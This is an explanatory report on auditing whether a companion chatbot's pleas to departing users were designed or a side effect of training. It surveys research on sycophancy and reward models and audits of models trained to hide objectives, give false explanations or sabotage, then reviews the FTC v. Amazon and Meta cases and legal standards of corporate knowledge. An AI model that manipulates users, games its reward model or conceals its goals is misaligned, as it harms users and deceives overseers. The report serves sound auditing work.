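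A related model is also a poor substitute for a deleted one. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved copies of open models from 30 lines of development. They wrote the assistant's first answer so that every copy started from the same position, then had the user disagree. A finished model's own later training strongly affected which questions it gave in on most. For one model, Tülu 3 70B, predicting those questions from the copy saved at the preceding stage was 90% precise, compared with 50% when predicting from a model with the same base but different later training. A sister model that a company offers as a replacement may therefore have a similar average score to the deleted model and still fail different users.

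Saved copies can also show more precisely when a behaviour changed. User disagreement made OLMo 3 7B more likely to abandon its answer, and this effect grew from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after the developers introduced data containing instructions. The timing makes the new data the likely cause, although other settings may also change between stages. An auditor can test goodbyes the same way by giving each saved copy the same conversation and letting it write only the final reply. Early copies may not handle chat formatting, so Huang and Cai labelled the turns in plain text.

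### Reading the scoring rules and testing the reward model

If the comparisons point to training, the auditor can check what that training rewarded, starting with the instructions to human raters and any rubric a model used to score answers. A line telling raters to prefer characters who "show they will miss the user" would almost prove that the behaviour was designed. Less obvious details matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that raters for one of Anthropic's public datasets had to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, which may encourage them to judge as the person being flattered.

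Rules against manipulation don't prove that training followed them. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the Gemma model chose between answers guided by the written principles for Anthropic's Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. The reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. So a company may show an investigator a sincere policy against flattery and still have trained its assistant to flatter.

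The auditor should therefore test the reward model. She could take several hundred goodbyes and write two replies to each, identical except that one adds a plea to stay. If the reward model usually scores the plea higher, then training with it favoured pleas. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes this method for features such as jargon. A language model rewrites an answer to strengthen one feature, and people judge 100 of the resulting pairs for comparison. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a stricter check by changing the suspected feature in both directions. If the reward model favours pleas, adding one should raise the score and removing one should lower it.

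The human judgements help to locate the cause, but they don't show whether a manager knew about the pleas. If people dislike the pleas and the reward model scores them highly, the reward model has learned something its raters didn't want. If the company's own raters also preferred them, the next step is to check whether the company instructed them to.

The reward model tested has to be the one the company used for the version in question, because reward models differ widely. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions they could judge correctly and measured how often they switched to a wrong answer after the user suggested it. The rates ranged from 12% to 87%, depending on the model and the set of questions. An attempt to remove the bias from inside the reward models cut one model's rate from 36.5% to 16% on one set of questions, but raised another's from 75.6% to 88.7%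 on a different set. A company that says it corrected its reward model should therefore be able to produce measurements taken after the correction.

### Searching the training data

Fine-tuning data are usually small enough to search for goodbyes. A keyword search will miss a plea for the user to stay if it uses unexpected words, so auditors also use semantic search, which finds passages with a similar meaning. Auditors who find pleas should record who wrote them, when they entered the data and what share of all goodbyes contain one. Fifty pleas among sixty goodbyes are much stronger evidence than fifty among ten thousand.

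Researchers can also search training data for a tendency instead of a phrase. Yang and colleagues gave three open models 450 questions with sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, and recorded how the models' internal activity differed between the two. They checked that shifting a model's activity toward or away from the sycophantic pattern made the model more or less sycophantic. They then measured how strongly each training dataset produced that pattern. For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets contained example answers for fine-tuning rather than human preference data.

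As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour. Neither does finding fifty pleas by hand. The direct test is to repeat the fine-tuning without the pleas and see whether the model still pleads. Probably only the company has everything needed to do that. The test may be expensive for a large model, but a smaller model trained on the same data can give a rough answer.

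### Audits of models with hidden objectives

All these methods assume that the auditor knows what to look for. Researchers have also tested whether auditors can find out what training did to a model without being told. The best-known test is reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to hide this.

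*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of training. The model first read invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring answers higher when they recommend films. It then learned to act on most of these biases, with a few held back to test whether it would exploit those too. Finally, it learned not to admit any of this when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found its objective. The fourth could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

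This setting is close to that of a chat assistant that learned to please its scorer, so the result is good evidence that investigators with deep access can uncover such training. It is limited evidence about intent, because the teams found out what the model had learned to pursue, and a company can unknowingly give a model an objective.

Later attempts have been less reliable. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, and that it often failed because it fixed on an early theory. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the figure to 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and on semantic search of the training data. In the open replication, two questioning tricks that had sometimes worked on the original model almost never worked. The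 researchers found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases, but they already knew the answer and weren't sure the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

The broadest test so far is *AuditBench* (2026), in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was correct. With ordinary chat alone it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Interpretability tools helped on some models but hurt on others, where noisy results distracted the investigator from better ideas. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

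Two of the behaviours planted in AuditBench were flattery and steering users towards emotional attachment, and the investigator found both reliably just by chatting. An auditor of a companion app will therefore seldom need interpretability to discover that the app manipulates people, but she would need it to find the cause, which wasn't part of the investigator's task in AuditBench.

Two follow-up papers make AuditBench's results look less settled. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved tool for pushing models towards honesty had success rates of 83% to 91% on one group of models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool. A tool's poor result may therefore reflect how it was built. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found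 that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. Its detection method worked on all seven, so some earlier failures may have occurred because the models barely showed the behaviour.

An investigator also needs to know how often an audit wrongly flags a harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a human auditor working with an AI auditor. The pair identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a wider doubt about this research. Researchers planted the behaviours with narrow training, and it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours will also find those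 that arise without being planted. Most manipulation that ordinary training produces in real products would be of the unplanted kind.

### The model's own explanation

The easiest method is to ask the chatbot why it pleads. Its answer, like the scratchpad reasoning in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, may not describe the real cause, and training can change the explanation without changing the behaviour. In the replication by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, a user asked the model why it had given a probability as both a percentage and odds. Before the concealment training, its answer cited a bias in the reward models used to train it. Afterwards, its answer was that it simply found the format helpful.

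*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem on 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some were trained to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation confidently, and some to give none. When the explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool, but an auditor of a real product doesn't know how its model was trained to explain itself. When the explanations were false or missing, the best tools improved predictions of the model's decisions by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and several gave no reliable benefit.

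A model's confession can also be false. When the AuditBench investigator used a tool meant to make models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. So if a companion app tells a user "my developers told me to keep you here", the auditor should treat the sentence as a lead. The model may be repeating its system prompt, which the auditor can read to check, or it may be imitating trapped robots in films.

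## Reading the company's records for purpose and knowledge

An auditor can establish that a chatbot pleads with users who are leaving, and even that fine-tuning taught it to, without learning whether anyone at the company knew. To find that out, she needs the company's records of what people there wrote, measured, approved and rejected, and when they did so.

The dates of the records matter as much as their contents. A manager may have gone ahead despite a researcher's email about guilt trips. The email points to a foreseen side effect if the researcher was predicting guilt trips before training, and to a retained one if she had found them in tests before launch. Companies retrain their assistants often, so a complaint about one version is also an early warning about the next.

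### What to request

| Stage | Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Product goals and bonus criteria | Which numbers the company wanted to raise, and who gained if they rose | Whether anyone expected manipulation to raise them |
| Before training | Reward definitions and weights | What training favoured, and how strongly | Whether the people who set the weights foresaw the result |
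| Before training | Rater guidelines and scoring rubrics | Whether someone asked for the behaviour | Whether raters followed the guidelines |
| Before launch | A/B test dashboards | Which version won, on which metric, and often who looked | Whether anyone read the conversations behind the numbers |
| Before launch | Launch approvals | Who decided, what information they had and what reasons they gave | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
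| Before launch | Staff warnings | That at least one employee expected the behaviour or had seen it | Whether the warning reached anyone who could act on it |
| After notice | User complaints | A date by which the company had received notice | Whether a person read them |
| After notice | Fixes proposed and refused | That the company knew of the behaviour and had a remedy available | Whether it had a good reason to refuse, such as a fix that broke something else |

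Goals and bonuses mostly show motive, and a general motive proves little. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, argues in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that design which holds young people's attention is Meta's business model "working as intended". That may be true, but most consumer apps gain from longer use, so that motive doesn't distinguish a company that scripted guilt trips from one that never noticed them. A bonus for reducing the share of users who complete a cancellation would show a much more specific motive.

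Refused fixes are usually the strongest evidence in the table. Someone has to describe a problem before anyone can reject a fix for it, so a refusal shows that people at the company knew about the problem and chose not to adopt the fix. Launch approvals can be almost as strong, and OpenAI's account of its April 2025 ChatGPT update is a rare public example.

### A/B tests as evidence

A typical A/B test leaves a record of the versions compared, the hypothesis, the metric used to pick the winner, any "guardrail" metrics that must not get worse, the result and the decision. The company has therefore already run the kind of randomised experiment that a regulator would otherwise need.

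Luguri and Strahilevitz ran such a test in public for *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They recruited a large sample of American adults, weighted to match the census, for a fifteen-minute online study. Participants spent the first ten minutes giving information about themselves. They then learned they had a place in an identity-theft protection plan, free at first and billed monthly later, which they could accept or decline. One group saw a plain choice. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as an accept button marked as recommended and an extra screen for anyone who wanted to decline. A third group saw aggressive dark patterns, including more screens with a countdown timer and a confusingly worded question.

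In the first group, 11.3% accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% in the second and 41.9% in the third. In a follow-up experiment that tested the patterns separately, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well. The price of the plan made little difference.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many people signed up because of the design, which matters in court. If the mild patterns deterred nobody, 11.3 of every 25.8 acceptances would have happened anyway, and the design produced the other 14.5, or 56%. The same calculation gives 73% for the aggressive patterns. A civil claimant usually has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, and if a design more than doubles sign-ups, any given subscriber more likely than not signed up because of it.

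When Strahilevitz presented the work to California's privacy regulator in 2022, he argued that the prevalence of dark patterns implies they work but does not prove it. In the paper's abstract, he and Luguri call their experiments the first public evidence of the patterns' power. A company that A/B tests its screens may have had private evidence from paying customers for years. Luguri and Strahilevitz also proposed that the FTC require audits for dark patterns in its consent decrees, the orders that settle its cases.

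The experiments also found that aggressive patterns provoked a backlash but mild ones didn't. A company's records can therefore show a large effect in testing but very few complaints, and the lack of complaints is no defence if the right people saw the test result.

### Choosing a number or choosing the manipulation

Luguri and Strahilevitz knew exactly how their screens differed because they wrote them. A company that tests two versions of a chat model may know only that one has newer weights. In that case, the test proves that the company knew a metric rose, but not that it knew why.

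Suppose the maker of a companion app compares two models, and 42% of new users come back after a week with model B, against 40% with model A. A manager ships B, which pleads with users when they say goodbye. If the file holds only the dashboard, the manager chose B for its return rate, and the pleading is an unnoticed side effect. If the hypothesis was "a little reluctance at goodbye will bring people back", somebody asked for the manipulation. If an analyst commented before launch that the gain came almost entirely from conversations in which the model begged users to stay, and the manager replied to the comment, the pleading is a side effect that the manager knew about and kept. The dashboard would look the same in all three cases, so the investigator should ask for hypotheses, comments and a list of everyone who opened the results.

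A later test can settle much of the doubt. If the company builds a version of B without the pleas, sees returns fall back to 40% and keeps using B, then it knew about the pleas and how much they raised returns, and it had an alternative. The company might answer that the version without the pleas also gave worse advice. If so, the guardrail metrics should show it.

One clingy winning version may be luck, but if every winner over a year was clingier than the last, it's hard to believe that nobody on the team noticed.

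### Wilful blindness

Some companies don't know a fact because they avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that such a defendant can be treated as if it knew only if it believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Carelessness and recklessness aren't enough, though some other legal rules require less.

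To show wilful blindness, an investigator has to find both a suspicion and an act of avoidance. For example, an analyst might write that the jump in returning users looks odd and ask to read 200 goodbyes. A director might then reply that he would rather not have that in writing and cancel the review. Other signs are that someone removed a safety test from the launch checklist after a bad result, or a guardrail metric from the dashboard. If no one thought of testing goodbyes, the company may have been negligent, but it wasn't wilfully blind.

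A company can have good reasons not to read users' conversations, above all privacy. But staff who can't open real chats can still hold test conversations, which takes very little time or money. If a company that cites privacy didn't run these tests either, it should be able to explain why.

If a company suspects a side effect but avoids confirming it, the side effect is still literally unnoticed. The investigator should record the suspicion and the avoidance separately, because a court may treat the two together as knowledge. In a federal trial against Meta in August 2026, a former engineer testified that Instagram took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13, according to a headline carried by ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). That phrase suggests wilful blindness, but the case settled before anyone ruled on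 it.

### FTC v. Amazon

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over its Prime subscription service, alleging that the company enrolled people without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The amended complaint alleged that about 35 million people had subscribed unknowingly, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

Five days before the FTC's case against Amazon went to trial, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2025) ruled on the issues it could decide without a jury. In one document the FTC had obtained, an Amazon employee wrote that "customers sign up without knowing they did". In another, unintentional enrolment was described as "an unspoken cancer" that the company needed to correct. Amazon's surveys of people who cancelled showed that many had signed up by accident. Staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", and its stated goal was to improve Amazon's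 ability to "retain members who attempt to cancel". Many of those who began cancelling but didn't finish used no Prime benefits over the next 90 days.

In Amazon's defense, several employees testified that only a small number of customers enrolled by accident. The company had also set up a "Shopper Frustration" team to improve matters, and the three executives the FTC had sued along with Amazon testified that they did not believe the process was deceptive. The judge treated what the defendants understood as disputed.

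The judge did rule that Amazon violated the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. He could see this from the order of the screens, without reading any emails. He left the jury to decide whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers had given informed consent and whether cancelling was simple.

The judge found that if Amazon was liable, two of the three executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be liable too, because of their "actual knowledge of, or reckless indifference to" the problems, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Value Added Resource's *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* quotes a passage in which the judge relied on how closely the two men had been involved in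 running Prime. Lindsay's liability would start in 2017 and Ghani's in October 2019, when each took up his post. An organisation chart with dates can therefore be evidence of knowledge. The judge left the liability of the third executive, who took direct charge of Prime only in 2021, for the trial.

A late fix can be evidence of what a company knew, as one detail in the ruling shows. The first button in the cancellation process read "Cancel My Benefits", or something similar, but pressing it cancelled nothing. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon relabelled it "Continue to Cancel", partly to manage customers' expectations. American customers didn't get the clearer label until October 2022, a year or so after Amazon began using it. The delay doesn't prove that Amazon intended to confuse Americans, since companies often roll out changes slowly, but it makes it hard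 for Amazon to claim it didn't know about the problem.

The trial began on 22 September 2025, and three days later the parties settled for $2.5 billion. The FTC announced a civil penalty of $1 billion and refunds of $1.5 billion. Neither the company nor the executives admitted guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). No jury decided whether Amazon had misled its customers or knew that it was breaking the law. The FTC would have had to prove that Amazon knew in order to win the penalty in court. The case therefore doesn't establish that Amazon deceived people on purpose, but it is good authority on what documents to look for and how judges treat senior managers.

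### The social-media cases against Meta

In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The jurors determined that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

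A judge then heard the state's claim that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. Much of the evidence was internal research, which shows, when read in date order, how a company's knowledge can build up.

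| Date | Record | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A report describing autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like" | Staff had linked particular features to a risk |
| June 2019 | A study finding that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" | Staff had measured a serious harm |
| May 2020 | "Teen Fundamentals", a presentation drawing on nearly 80 internal studies, which called teenagers "very vulnerable" | Staff understood the users' weakness |
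| August 2022 | "Late Night Use", which reported signs of problematic use in 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users | Staff knew roughly how common the problem was |
| June 2023 | "Youth Well-being", which noted that engagement especially drove what teenagers saw | The company was still ranking posts this way five years after the first report |

In this report's terms, the judge found something like a foreseen or retained side effect, since Meta wanted engagement and knew what came with it. He didn't need to find that anyone wanted teenagers to lose sleep, and the records in the table don't show that anyone did. Some of the evidence reached him through expert witnesses, including Damon McCoy, who testified that people inside Meta considered these features dark patterns.

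The result also didn't depend entirely on knowledge. New Mexico's nuisance statute requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly", but the older judge-made law of nuisance doesn't, and the judge found a nuisance under both. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* makes the same point. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund and change some features, but refused to order a redesign of the recommendation algorithms, as PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reports. Meta has said it will appeal, so the findings may be overturned.

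In a short passage on Meta's chatbots, the judge called people's misuse of them "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". Meta had claimed to be surprised by this misuse, even though it had presented evidence that teenagers often got around its safety tools. So what a company learned from an older product can count against it when it launches a new one.

The larger case, brought by nearly every state, ended without a judgment. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified on 25 August and denied hiding information about the app's safety, and the parties announced a settlement the next day. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the states' share as up to $17 billion over ten years, while Meta said it would pay up to $18 billion in total. Meta also agreed to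 set default time limits for users under 18 and to accept an independent auditor, who will have wide access to its information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed court approval when it was announced.

The states had alleged that Meta knew its product was dangerous and lied about it, but the settlement decided neither point. The privacy group EPIC notes in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue. Other juries may therefore still rule on the same documents.

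Both companies' records concerned features that people had built and named, such as autoplay. A chatbot's pleas may have no name inside the company and no team responsible for them, so an investigator should expect fewer records about them and shouldn't conclude much from the absence of a memo.

### How investigators get the records

The FTC's usual tool is the civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that lets it require documents, written answers and testimony before suing. If the company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to a person familiar with them cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The demands cover documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the FTC also plans to make executives testify. A company could provide all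 of this without handing over a reward definition or a rater guideline, so anyone investigating manipulation should request those by name.

The FTC can also use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with companion-style chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. Those questions cover most of the timeline above.

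Such a study often ends in a staff report on the industry and need not lead to a case against anyone. The FTC's earlier study of social-media and video companies began in December 2020 and did not produce its report until September 2024. The chatbot orders are therefore more useful to an outside investigator as a model list of questions than as a source of evidence about one product.

The European Commission's strongest powers under the Digital Services Act apply to very large platforms and search engines. It can demand information from them, inspect their premises and require them to explain how their algorithms work. Under the AI Act, it can ask makers of general-purpose models for documentation and evaluate the models itself. National authorities enforce that Act's ban on manipulation, and national consumer authorities can require documents from ordinary traders.

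Under the new Product Liability Directive, if an injured person presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise.

Discovery in American courts usually gives the most access to a company's records, because each side can demand any relevant documents within reason and question witnesses under oath. It may soon be used to examine chat assistants, since eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws in October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

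Whatever power an investigator uses to obtain the records, the first request should be for a glossary of project, metric and experiment names. Someone who searched Amazon's files only for "cancellation" could have missed every document that called the cancellation process "Iliad."

### How records mislead

A striking phrase can lose much of its meaning when quoted out of context. TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* repeats the FTC's account of the "unspoken cancer" remark without adding that the document described a problem the company needed to correct. The full sentence is still good evidence that someone at Amazon knew about the problem, but it also shows an employee pressing for a remedy rather than enjoying the proceeds. Similarly, wanting to "retain members who attempt to cancel" need not mean wanting to confuse them, since one page of the Iliad process offered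 other payment plans. An investigator should read the whole thread, find out who received it and check whether the company adopted what the writer proposed, because brainstorming documents contain many bad ideas that are never acted on.

The word "engagement" is similarly ambiguous. In the records of a company that makes a homework tutor, it may mean that pupils finish their exercises. The metric's definition usually makes the meaning clear. A useful check is whether the number would fall if the assistant solved the user's problem faster, as minutes per session would but the share of problems solved would not.

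The investigator should ask for the whole distribution of time spent, because an average can hide heavy use by a small group and so favour the company. OpenAI answered the states partly by pointing out that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but a few of them could still be spending hours on it each night. Meta's internal data showed that the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers by time spent on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day.

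Some documents will be missing because the company claims legal privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an ordinary product discussion doesn't make the discussion privileged. In American litigation, a company normally has to list what it withholds, and the other side can challenge the list. A valid claim isn't a sign of guilt, and a burst of emails to lawyers just after a complaint may only mean the company took the complaint seriously.

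Other records will no longer exist. Companies delete chat logs on a schedule, often for privacy, and teams overwrite reward settings when they start the next training run. In American federal courts, a company that should expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it fails, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. So a dashboard lost before anyone complained is very weak evidence, though one deleted the week after a subpoena may be strong evidence. In either case, the launch email, the analysts' testimony and chats that users saved may still reveal what the dashboard showed.

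## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

By the end of an investigation, an auditor may know how often a chatbot pleads with departing users, which part of the product causes the pleas, and what some of the company's staff wrote about them. In her finding, she still has to name one of the four origins and state what period the finding covers and how confident she is. Occasionally one document is conclusive, but more often she has several inconclusive clues and is missing some of the records she wanted.

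### Inferring intent from circumstances

Courts can't observe a defendant's state of mind either. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that even criminal courts ordinarily infer intent from conduct and circumstances. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the criminal law of many American states, ranks culpable states of mind from most to least serious as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The four origins roughly follow this ranking. A company that writes pleas into its training examples acts with purpose. If it expects the pleas, or finds them and releases the assistant anyway, it acts with knowledge, or with recklessness if it saw only a serious risk. If it never noticed them, it was negligent at most.

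Gervais and Nay also propose that the law sometimes treat an AI system's own conduct as intentional and attribute it to the company, much as it already holds companies to contracts their software makes without human review. That may be a sensible way to decide who pays, but it doesn't help establish where the behavior came from, because the chatbot seems equally purposeful in all four cases.

### Knowledge scattered among employees

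Suppose a tester logs forty pleas in a file that nobody else opens. An analyst sees that more users are returning but doesn't know why. A manager who has spoken to neither of them approves the release. Courts may differ on whether the company "knew" about the pleas.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly moved more than $10,000 in cash in a single visit by splitting it into smaller sums, and the bank didn't file the legally required reports. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The appeal court upheld the conviction. In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Elliott illustrates the usual objection with a tax preparer whose employee unknowingly files a false return because the colleague who knew about the error was out sick. Adding their knowledge together makes the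 firm a knowing wrongdoer, though neither employee did anything wrong.

The D.C. Circuit (2010) refused to combine knowledge in this way in a civil fraud case. A contractor had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission while also working for companies with a stake in the subject, and the trial judge had told jurors to pool everything its employees knew. The appeal court threw out the fraud verdict because jurors could have based it on a mere failure of communication. It left the government two other ways to prove knowledge under the False Claims Act. The government could show that particular employees knew, or recklessly failed to know, that the company was breaking its duty to disclose such conflicts of interest. It could also show that the company's structure had kept it from learning the facts, which may amount to deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

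Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that other courts remain divided about pooled knowledge, particularly in civil cases, and have generally rejected attempts to build a "collective intent" from it. Securities law can also require investors to connect the employees who knew of a problem to the company's misleading statements about it, as the Second Circuit ruled in a case described in Proskauer's *Corporate Scienter Requires Link Between Employees with Knowledge and the Alleged Misstatements*. The tester's log would therefore not be enough to establish that a public claim that "our companion never manipulates" was securities fraud.

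Diamantis argues in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that if prosecutors must find one employee who knew everything, companies gain from keeping employees ignorant. Pooling employees' knowledge removes that incentive, but critics quoted in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* object that it can punish negligence as if it were a knowing crime. Elliott suggests asking instead whether the company's systems could take in and act on the information it needed to obey the law. For a companion app, that would mean asking whether anyone had the job of reading the test logs and whether a bad result could delay a launch.

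Australian judges have gone further in reading a company's state of mind from its systems. In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered a college that enrolled students on government loans and had removed safeguards against a known risk that people would sign up unwittingly or for unsuitable courses. The court unanimously found this unconscionable and held an executive liable as an accessory (Sparke Helmore, *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*). Drawing on two of the judgments, Bant argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) that a company shows its state of mind through the systems it uses, including automated ones, so a court need not find a guilty individual.

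An investigator doesn't have to resolve this disagreement. She can record who knew what, and when, and let the court decide whether to combine what each person knew. We would call the pleas a retained side effect only if someone who knew about them could have stopped the release, or told someone who could. By that test, the pleas in the tester's file are still an unnoticed side effect, but the finding should mention the file.

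### Combining the clues

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clue favours an explanation. It is the probability of seeing the clue if the explanation is true, divided by the probability if it is false. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether someone specified the pleas. She starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, based on what she knows about similar products, and then finds two clues.

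| Clue | Probability if specified | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pleas become much rarer without the system prompt | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| The pleas began on the day the company changed the prompt | 40% | 10% | 4 |

If the clues are independent, she multiplies the starting odds by both ratios:

1/4 × 3 × 4 = 3

The odds are now 3 to 1, or 75%. But these two clues overlap, because a harmless instruction to be "warm and devoted" could have set off the pleas by accident and produced both of them. Once she knows that the prompt matters, the matching date is less surprising under either explanation. She might now expect it 50% of the time if someone specified the pleas and 25% if nobody did. That reduces the second ratio to 2, so the clues are jointly worth 6:

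1/4 × 6 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 equal a probability of 60%. Both results meet the usual civil standard, which requires only that a fact be more likely than not. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages in California needs "clear and convincing" evidence, which the Congressional Research Service says must make the fact "highly probable". In a survey reported in *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, 124 judges put that standard at 73% on average. By that measure, an auditor who forgot about the overlap would wrongly think she had met the higher standard.

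Her starting odds matter just as much:

| Starting odds | Clues worth 12 | Clues worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 57% | 40% |
| 1 to 4 | 75% | 60% |
| 1 to 1 | 92% | 86% |

The calculation also treats the other three origins as one. Suppose the auditor's final probabilities are 45% for specified, 10% for foreseen, 30% for retained and 15% for unnoticed. No single origin is more likely than not, but the first three add up to an 85% chance that the company asked for the pleas, expected them or knew about them. If the law requires only knowledge, she can find that the company knew without choosing among those three.

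Courts rarely reason this way, and with good reason are cautious about it. Nobody has counted how often pleas begin on the day of a prompt change, so precise-looking ratios may only be guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes criticism that began with the legal scholar Laurence Tribe in 1971, and one dissenting judge called trying to quantify proof beyond reasonable doubt a search for "fool's gold".

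Calculating probabilities can also lead to findings that seem unjust. If 80% of companion apps scripted their pleas, the starting odds alone would meet the civil standard against an app nobody had examined. Courts want evidence about the particular defendant. They also usually apply the standard to each element of a claim separately, rather than to all of them together. An auditor might be 70% sure that the prompt caused the pleas and, if it did, 70% sure that its author wanted them. Each element meets the standard, but the chance that both are true is only 49%.

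The arithmetic is still useful as a private check. To do it, the auditor has to consider how often she would see each clue if nobody had planned anything, and whether she is counting the same fact twice. In the finding, she should list the clues and state her confidence in words.

### When the company holds the evidence

Some of the evidence that would settle whether manipulation was designed or a side effect of training exists only inside the company. Article 9 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets courts order disclosure that is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, so a company can't refuse just because its reward weights are confidential. Under recital 42, the company may also have to compile information it already has into a new document. A claimant could therefore ask for a table of the reward settings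 used for each version of a chatbot.

Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, provided the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* notes that it is not yet known how serious a failure to disclose must be before the court presumes a defect.

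The presumptions build on earlier case law. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that courts could treat a pacemaker as defective because it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that that particular device was faulty.

None of these presumptions concerns purpose. A company that withholds its launch file may have to compensate a user for a defective chatbot, but the court won't have found that anyone intended the pleas. An investigator shouldn't cite the judgment as proof that they were designed.

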